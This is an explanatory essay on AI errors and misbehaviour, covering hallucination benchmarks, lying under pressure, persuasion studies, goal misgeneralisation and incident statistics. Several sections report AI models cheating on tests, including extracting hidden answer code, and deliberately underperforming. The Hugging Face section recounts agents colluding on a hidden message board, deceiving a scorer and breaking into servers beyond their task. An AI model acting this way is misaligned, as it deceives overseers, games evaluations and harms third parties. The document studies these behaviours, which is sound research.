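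There is some evidence that models guess even when they could have given a true answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on terms and entities that do not exist. The models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether such a thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. At least some of the models could apparently tell that a term was invented, but explained it anyway when the question presupposed that it existed.

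Among the main models tested, the rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. These models are fairly old and small. Models that more often declined to explain invented terms also tended to decline more often when the term was real, so some of the apparent honesty may just be a general tendency not to answer.

### Hallucination rates in 2026

Published hallucination rates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a set of rankings from a company that compares AI models, includes a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues.

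Scores have risen quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 43.

Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Subtracting its index score from its accuracy implies that it answered about 24% of questions wrongly and declined or got partly right only about 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. For Fable 5.1 this rate is nearly three-quarters, which means that one of the most knowledgeable models of 2026 still guessed at most of what it did not know.

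The lowest hallucination rate in the September rankings was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declines most questions. A program that declined every question would score 0%, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. More impressively, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that on 7 November, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4.2%, among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If a model had that rate and got 60% of the questions right, it would give wrong answers to 4.2% of the remaining 40%, or about 1.7% of all questions.

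A year earlier, the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). If the figure for Carbon is confirmed after release, knowledgeable models can differ greatly in how much they guess. That would support the view that guessing depends largely on how developers train a model and is not simply a result of how much the model knows.

AI systems make false statements more often on harder questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases. Without search, the same model hallucinated in about 60%. Newer models may do better.

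On the research questions, search cut the share of answers citing wrong or invented sources from 38.6% to 7%. The share with claims their sources did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search can supply a missing fact, but a model may still read a real source and add details that are not in it.

Progress has been slower in programming. Models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and a criminal can publish malware under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five recent models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned. The best model in a similar test of 2024 models had a rate of 3.59%. The inventions are inadequacies, since the programmer wanted working code, but they also help an attacker who had no part in producing them.

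### Repeating human errors

Models give some false answers because they have learned their training text too well. Text from the web includes people's superstitions and mistakes, and a model trained on it learns those too. If many websites wrongly gave a drug's daily limit as 400 mg, a model that imitated them well would give the same figure.

Whether a copied error counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an influential earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines truth only by the source documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it states something that Wikipedia does not contain, so a copied error is not a hallucination. The 2025 paper assumes for its main proofs that the training text contains no errors, and treats copied errors separately as "garbage in, garbage out".

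The classic test for such copying is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception, on subjects from health to conspiracy theories. *TruthfulQA* calls the resulting errors imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely to occur in text like the training text. It contrasts them with an error OpenAI's GPT-3 made when it multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812. The correct product is 152,643, and GPT-3 got it wrong because it had failed to learn multiplication, since there is no popular myth about the answer.

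This distinction led to the prediction that a larger model would make fewer mistakes in arithmetic but repeat more myths, because it learns more from its training text. The results of 2021 matched the prediction. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true answer about glass reflecting light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

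The test exaggerates the problem in some ways. For just over half of the set, Lin and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which made the test harder for that model in particular. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, so a small model could score well by saying little of substance.

Instructions that encouraged GPT-3 to be more truthful affected its truthfulness score, but had no significant effect on how often its answers were both true and informative. Even the best version produced such answers to only 21% of questions. The instructions seem to have made GPT-3 more cautious without drawing out much hidden knowledge, so it probably could not have given the true answer to many of the questions.

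Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *The MASK Benchmark* that the trend with size reversed in still larger models, which became more truthful on TruthfulQA as size increased. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training also reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In Full Fact's ten-week test in 2026, the chatbots mostly resisted well-established misinformation.

Chatbots did less well with fresh rumours. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, sometimes after Full Fact had published articles about the claims. Developers can hardly train a model against a rumour that started yesterday, the way they can against an old myth about vaccines.

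As described in LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information*, a BMJ Open study of chatbots' medical answers fits this pattern. Experts judged half of the chatbots' answers to 50 questions "problematic", a broader category than false. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, two topics notorious for misinformation, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. The scientific evidence on nutrition is also less clear, which may explain some of the difference.

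An imitative falsehood is an inadequacy in a model used as a medical adviser, but it comes from a capability, the model's skill at reproducing human writing. The same kind of answer would be correct for a historian who wants to know what people in 2021 believed about broken mirrors.

### Statements against belief

A model may also give a wrong answer when it can produce the right one. Ordinary tests of truthfulness cannot detect this, because they compare the model's answer with the facts and not with the answer it would otherwise have given. A company could therefore build a more knowledgeable model, see a higher score and mistakenly conclude that the model had become more honest.

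Ren and colleagues built MASK to separate the two properties. Accuracy is whether a model's belief matches the facts, and honesty is whether its statement matches its belief. They use "belief" to mean an answer the model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else, and they do not claim that a model believes things as a person does.

Each of the roughly 1,500 test cases contains a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test then has three steps:

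1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to lie, for example by having it write a press statement for someone who would benefit from the falsehood. Separately, it answers neutral questions about the same proposition three times, and for yes-or-no propositions two indirect questions as well.
2. Another language model works out which answer to the proposition each response implies. It records vague responses as evasions and inconsistent neutral answers as no belief.
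3. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief, and the belief with the facts. If the statement and the belief differ, the model has lied.

Suppose the drug's actual limit is 40 mg. A model that believes the limit is 400 mg and says so is honest but inaccurate. A model that says 400 mg while believing the limit is 40 mg is dishonest, even though its belief is accurate. If a model wrongly believed the limit was 400 mg but said 40 mg under pressure, MASK would count its true statement as a lie.

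The ten models in the main comparison lied in between 26.6% of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2), with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, since many responses were evasive. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more facts but be less honest. Computing power had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order and −1 that they put them in opposite orders.

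These results come from early 2025 models, which newer ones have replaced, and from prompts that Ren and colleagues wrote to provoke lies, so they do not show how often chatbots lie in everyday use. The automatic judgements agreed with human ones in 86.4% of a sample, so individual results can be wrong. The definition of lying also requires an intention to mislead, which Ren and colleagues built into the scenarios but did not check for in each response. Still, errors in the automatic judgements would have to be strongly biased to explain why accuracy and honesty moved in opposite directions.

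Whether someone wanted the false statement depends on the kind of pressure put on the model. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds in the MASK benchmark. In one, a user asks for disinformation. Another tests whether the model will maintain a false statement it has already made, which may be something no one wants.

If the drug's seller instructs a chatbot to hide the true limit, the chatbot works as the seller intended but fails the patient. One could call this a capability or an inadequacy, depending on whose purpose counts. In either case, giving the model more medical knowledge would not help, because it already has the correct limit.

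### Falsehood as a skill

When a novelist asks for a scene in which a doctor prescribes a fatal overdose, a good answer includes a wrong dose. Kalai and colleagues therefore exempt fiction from the falsehoods that post-training should remove. But a model that can write a convincing fictional doctor can probably also help a fraudster pose as a real one. False statements of this kind result from a capability, and their danger depends largely on how well the model persuades people.

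*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured this in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes with those in a control group. They also used another AI system to check 466,769 factual claims the models had made. That system's ratings of a sample of claims correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

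Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But several methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points | Effect on share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
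| OpenAI's later post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a Llama model to make up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

Surprisingly, telling a model to use facts can lower its accuracy, most likely because the instruction makes it produce many more claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under that instruction and fewer than ten under others, and it may have run out of solid evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that 29.7% of claims would be inaccurate if the most persuasive methods were combined, compared with 16% on average.

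The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. The Llama model instructed to invent information was no more persuasive for it, though this is only weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims added no detectable persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims look more like a by-product. In most of these conversations, someone wanted the model to persuade and nobody asked it to say anything false, so the same messages showed both its capability to persuade and its inadequacy at getting facts right.

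Later experiments compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a preprint first released in June 2026 and since revised, reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the topics, prepare in advance and win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models still changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more. They also beat professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised donations by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6%.

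The AI models' advantage apparently came from volume. They almost instantly wrote messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Models limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

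When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers who chatted with a stranger for a median of about 14 minutes, longer than most voters would spend talking to a political chatbot.

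Accuracy varied widely between models in these experiments, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. Better training could reduce the number of false statements such models make by accident. It would not necessarily make them less useful to a propagandist, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and a model that can answer accurately can still write falsehoods on request.

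## Systems that can do a task properly but do not

Lacking the ability to do a task is plainly an inadequacy. A system that has the ability but fails anyway is harder to classify, because more ability would not help and the ability need not be dangerous in itself. The problem is the system's propensity, or how it tends to behave. For example, a chatbot may be able to give the right drug dose but give a wrong one under pressure.

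### Misaligned or incompetent

An early attempt to test for this difference involved Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on public code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) called a system misaligned if people want it to do a task and it can but "chooses" not to, and "just incompetent" if it lacks the ability. They were unsure how far a language model can have intentions, so they also gave a more precise definition that doesn't refer to intentions.

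Suppose a model produces output B when the user would prefer output A. It is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

1. It is capable of producing A.
2. It is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model counts as "capable" of a task here if someone can get it to perform the task by rewording the prompt, training it on a little extra data or altering its internals, as long as the method draws out an existing ability. This is the same idea as elicitation, applied to a task that users want done. Under the second condition, an honest misunderstanding is not misalignment, as when a model uses British spelling for an American who has given no hint of where she lives.

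OpenAI had trained Codex to continue code in ways typical of its training data. Chen and colleagues therefore expected it to follow flawed code with more flawed code, even if it could do better. They used 158 short programming problems, each with tests that check whether a solution works. For 30 of the problems, they wrote solutions with a subtle bug, such as a loop that runs one time too many. Each prompt began with three other problems solved correctly, three solved with bugs, or no examples. Some prompts also told the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

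Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than it could write after correct ones, and this gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall after buggy examples than smaller models did.

The results after correct examples are good evidence that Codex met the first condition. The evidence for the second is weaker, because Chen and colleagues only assumed that the model would be easy to train to detect the instruction. They also considered whether Codex merely lacked robustness, since it might have been unable to write good code after the buggy examples if they were unusual enough. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of bad code and they had chosen common kinds of bug.

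A later test shows how hard it can be to tell the two explanations apart. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the potential bug inside the unfinished program that a model had to complete. On one set of problems, success rates fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. Sometimes the models wrote much the same code as they had without the bug. At other times a model may have recognised the bug and changed its answer, but failed to work around it. This second kind of failure would be incompetence, but both kinds lower the score in the same way.

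Chen and colleagues wanted to separate misalignment from incompetence because they expected misalignment to get worse as models improved. They warned that a highly capable model trained to win users' approval might write harmful code that looks good even on careful inspection, which an incompetent programmer would find difficult to do.

### A skilled player with the wrong goal

A system can also learn a skill properly but use it to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an AI agent by rewarding it only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

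They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. It had kept its skill but lost its apparent goal, because moving right and getting the coin had earned exactly the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

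To make the contrast precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path through a level, which they write as τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal R. The other is that it is a mere device d, which follows a pattern of behaviour without pursuing anything. The probability of the path under each explanation is

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals, and

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices.

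Here η is how plausible each goal or device was before anyone saw the path. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent is greater than p_device on average. Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only for a simple grid world. For the video games, they proposed a goal that would explain what the agent did.

The success rate alone can hide this problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication of the experiment, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, which could be mistaken for moderate skill at collecting coins. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the small difference could be due to the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

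Practice on more levels of the same kind would not have helped, because running right earned the reward in all of them. But Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more often if just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) scattered coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

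It is doubtful whether the original agent would count as misaligned under Chen and colleagues' definition. It had never needed to tell a coin from a wall, so it may not have recognised the coin in a new place. If so, it had the skill to reach the coin but could not identify it, and even this famous example of skill without the right goal includes an ordinary inadequacy.

The right goal is also sometimes unclear. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the agent could not have learned from its training which one mattered.

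Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incapable one, because it can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable agent can only cause accidents. Accidents can kill, as the Tempe crash did, but they become rarer as a system gets better at driving. More skill would not correct the CoinRun agent's goal, and the agent would only reach the wall sooner. These experiments used small neural networks in simple games, so they show that the failure is possible but not how common it is in current systems.

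### Where reward hacking belongs

Gipiškis and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking under robustness, among the inadequacies. The label fits goal misgeneralisation fairly well, since the CoinRun agent's score fell when conditions changed. But it would also fit an agent that fell into the lava whenever the scenery changed. Before choosing new training levels, an engineer would have to find out whether the agent had pursued the wrong goal or had been unable to navigate the level.

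Reward hacking fits less well. Suppose a cleaning robot earns points whenever its camera detects no dirt, and it learns to cover the camera. It can do this in the room where its designers trained it, so the problem comes from the reward rather than from a change in conditions. Gipiškis and colleagues have a separate heading, "training that incentivizes unwanted behavior", where reward hacking would fit better.

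The label "inadequacy" could also mislead readers into expecting the problem to fade as models improve. Software that is better at recognising people will miss fewer pedestrians, but a cleverer robot may find more ways to cover its camera. Reward hacking could get worse with more computing power, as the risks from inherent capabilities do. It could also get worse with imperfect training signals, which Gipiškis and colleagues link to the risks from failures. A separate heading for propensities, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, would at least not create the expectation that the problem will fade.

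### Three estimates for one model

Reward hacking also makes capabilities harder to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

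METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of setup. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such runs:

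| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. To see how this can happen, suppose a model tries a long task ten times, succeeds honestly in three runs, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% (three out of six) if the testers discard them, and 70% if they count as successes. How the testers treat the cheating runs therefore determines whether the model falls below, at or above the 50% mark.

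Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, which depends on its propensities as well as its skill. This may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing result by any means, which might interest someone worried about hacking. But finding the answer to a week-long task in a hidden file does not show that the model can do a week's work.

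Discarding the cheating runs best fits the idea that a capability is what a system can do when it tries, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The remaining tasks may also be unrepresentative if the model cheats mainly when a task is hard.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and even the lowest figure depends on whether the testers caught the cheating. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account,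 although METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to their review.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A model could also deliberately perform badly on a test, so that its score understated its ability.

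### Consistent errors and random ones

Reward hacking is a consistent kind of error, since the model's behaviour serves a goal, though not the intended one. Other failures are more like noise. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind will be more common as models become more capable and their tasks get harder. They usually ran each model on the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

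error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Programming tests provide a simple illustration. Suppose a model's code passes a test with probability p, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − p. The average score is p, so bias² is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the total error gives

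error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

| Chance of passing | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The model that passes 90% of the time and the one that passes 10% of the time have equal variance, so the first is no more erratic than the second. Its error-incoherence is nine times as high only because its bias is so low, so a high value can be a sign of a good model.

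Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family) on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. The greater difficulty of longer tasks does not fully explain this, because among runs on the same question, errors were more incoherent in the longer runs, while accuracy was similar.

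The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than how to pursue it steadily.

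Averaging several answers reduces the error from variance in proportion to the number of answers, but does not reduce the error from bias. It is also impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a file cannot be averaged.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. Part of a model's bias comes from falling short of the training objective, and part from the difference between that objective and what the designers wanted. A more capable model may eliminate the shortfall and most of the variance, leaving the faulty objective as the main source of error. They believe the objectives in their tasks had no significant fault of this kind, so their experiments do not measure the sort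 of cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. Their argument does, however, give a reason to expect it.

The paper drew several replies online. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that bias due to a lack of ability differs from bias due to a lack of propensity. It adds that a model could have very high error-incoherence and still make very few errors, which would not be reassuring if its goals were bad. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherence combines at least three problems with different causes and fixes. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could explain the results.

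Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post and amended it, but defended the paper. He agreed that the relationship with model size is complex but maintained that the one with task length is "extremely robust". He was puzzled by the contrast between ability and propensity. He wrote that a propensity is just a tendency to behave in some way, and that a lack of ability could cause one.

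This is a fair definition, but the critics have the better argument when it comes to classifying risks. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, its errors were random and caused by ignorance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question makes consistent errors, but it can't do better either. Dividing errors into bias and variance shows an engineer whether averaging would help, but not whether the model could have done the task properly.

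### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 misbehaved persistently and together. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them access to records at its offices but did not pay them.

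OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not get them into the program. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible for this reason. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also read their records to check how they had obtained the codes, so hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the scorer.

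The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine.

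The investigation in August found that the agents knew they were breaking their instructions, which clearly limited them to the specified flaw. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined it because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. These findings contradict a suggestion made in July by Fortune (2026), which said that the models might not have considered their work cheating and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The findings are strong evidence for the second condition of Chen and colleagues, that the system can tell what people want from it.

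The first condition is less straightforward, since no agent could have done an impossible task as instructed. But they could presumably have stopped and reported that the task was impossible, and they could at least have left Hugging Face alone.

Ordinary reward hacking does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

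The incident therefore involved dangerous capabilities, harmful propensities and inadequate safeguards. The agents were skilled enough to break into a real company, and they went beyond their task. OpenAI's isolation measures failed to contain them, and the company acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

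The evidence about propensity is less certain than the evidence about capability. Hugging Face's servers show what the agents could do, but the account of why they did it comes largely from the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. They found that it made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about. They also could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

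## What incident records, experts and researchers emphasise

In records of past harm, AI systems that performed badly far outnumber those with dangerous capabilities, but dangerous capabilities rank first when experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2030. These findings are unusually easy to compare because both sources use the MIT taxonomy, which has separate subdomains for dangerous capabilities (7.2) and lack of capability or robustness (7.3).

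### Incidents so far

In late July 2026, 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database had labels from the MIT taxonomy:

| Domain | Incidents | Most common subdomains | Left for its other subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (193); disinformation, surveillance and influence (84) | 6 |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | Lack of capability or robustness (253) | 8 |
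| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (115) | 104 |
| 3. Misinformation | 109 | False or misleading information (105) | 4 |
| 2. Privacy and security | 76 | None among the five most common | 76 |
| 5 and 6. Human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms | 40 | None among the five most common | 40 |

The eight remaining incidents in domain 7 are split between dangerous capabilities and other subdomains, such as lack of transparency, so dangerous capabilities account for less than 1% of all incidents. Lack of capability or robustness accounts for 26%, which makes it at least 30 times as common. The same subtraction leaves only six incidents for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2). These figures assume that each incident's subdomain falls within its labelled domain.

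AI capabilities have done more harm than the eight incidents under 7.2 suggest. That category is limited to mass harm, so a criminal's use of a cloned voice to defraud a pensioner would count as fraud, even though it requires software that works well. The 283 misuse incidents slightly outnumber the 253 failures, but adding the 105 cases of false information, which MIT defines as inadvertent, brings the total for inadequacies to 358. This comparison is rough because some misuse exploits a weakness in AI rather than a strength, but the two sides are much closer than 253 to eight.

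The causal labels can also be misleading. The database lists a human as the main cause of 281 incidents but classes 416 as intentional, so at least 127 incidents must be both intentional and caused mainly by AI. MIT's definition counts an AI system as the cause when it generates harmful content. Many of the 127 are therefore probably cases in which a person used AI to make a deepfake, rather than cases in which the AI acted maliciously.

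### Press reports and automatic labels

The database relies heavily on news reports, which are more likely to cover visible harms. A robotaxi that drives into a construction zone may make the news the same day, but a hospital program that ranks patients badly could do harm for years before anyone noticed, and a terrorist who learned something useful from a chatbot would keep quiet about it. The database therefore misses harm from both inadequacies and capabilities, and nobody knows which it undercounts more.

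Nearly all the labelled incidents (958 of 988) arose after deployment. If a developer finds a dangerous capability in a test and withholds the model, there may be no incident to report. The counts also do not include how often people used each kind of system, so 253 failures could reflect very unreliable technology or very widespread use. Even a change in the share of failures would be hard to interpret, since a surge in deepfake fraud would reduce that share even if the number of failures stayed the same.

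Software assigned the MIT labels in the database. Each incident gets only one domain, although some, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, belong in more than one. Counts for rare categories are especially sensitive to labelling errors. If the software had wrongly put eight incidents in 7.3 instead of elsewhere in domain 7, correcting them would double the number of domain 7 incidents outside 7.3.

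MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this approach. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using only the incident reports. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final classifications, which MIT compared with those of eight language models.

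For ratings with a natural order, such as the severity of harm, MIT measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(w · O) / Σ(w · E).

The sums cover every possible pair of ratings. O is how often a pair occurred, E is how often it would occur by chance, and w is the squared distance between the two ratings. If one reviewer rates an incident 1 and the other rates it 4, the disagreement counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

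Agreement between the reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on risk level under the EU's AI Act, which researchers conventionally call "fair" and "moderate" respectively. The low agreement on severity is a particular problem for comparing the damage done by capabilities and inadequacies, because adding up damage requires consistent ratings. However, kappa can also be low when nearly all ratings are the same. This may have lowered the severity score, since the reviewers rated each incident for ten types of harm and most incidents probably involved only a few.

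The models did about as well as the reviewers on most of the taxonomies. On subdomains, some models did worse than the reviewers by about one incident in ten, a gap MIT does not consider meaningful. After MIT improved the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies and gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time.

The human baseline is easier to beat than it sounds. MIT compared the two reviewers with each other before their discussion, but compared the models with the consensus the reviewers reached afterwards. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent and they never make the same mistake, they will agree in only 64% of cases. A model that is right 65% of the time would then beat the baseline despite being less accurate than either reviewer.

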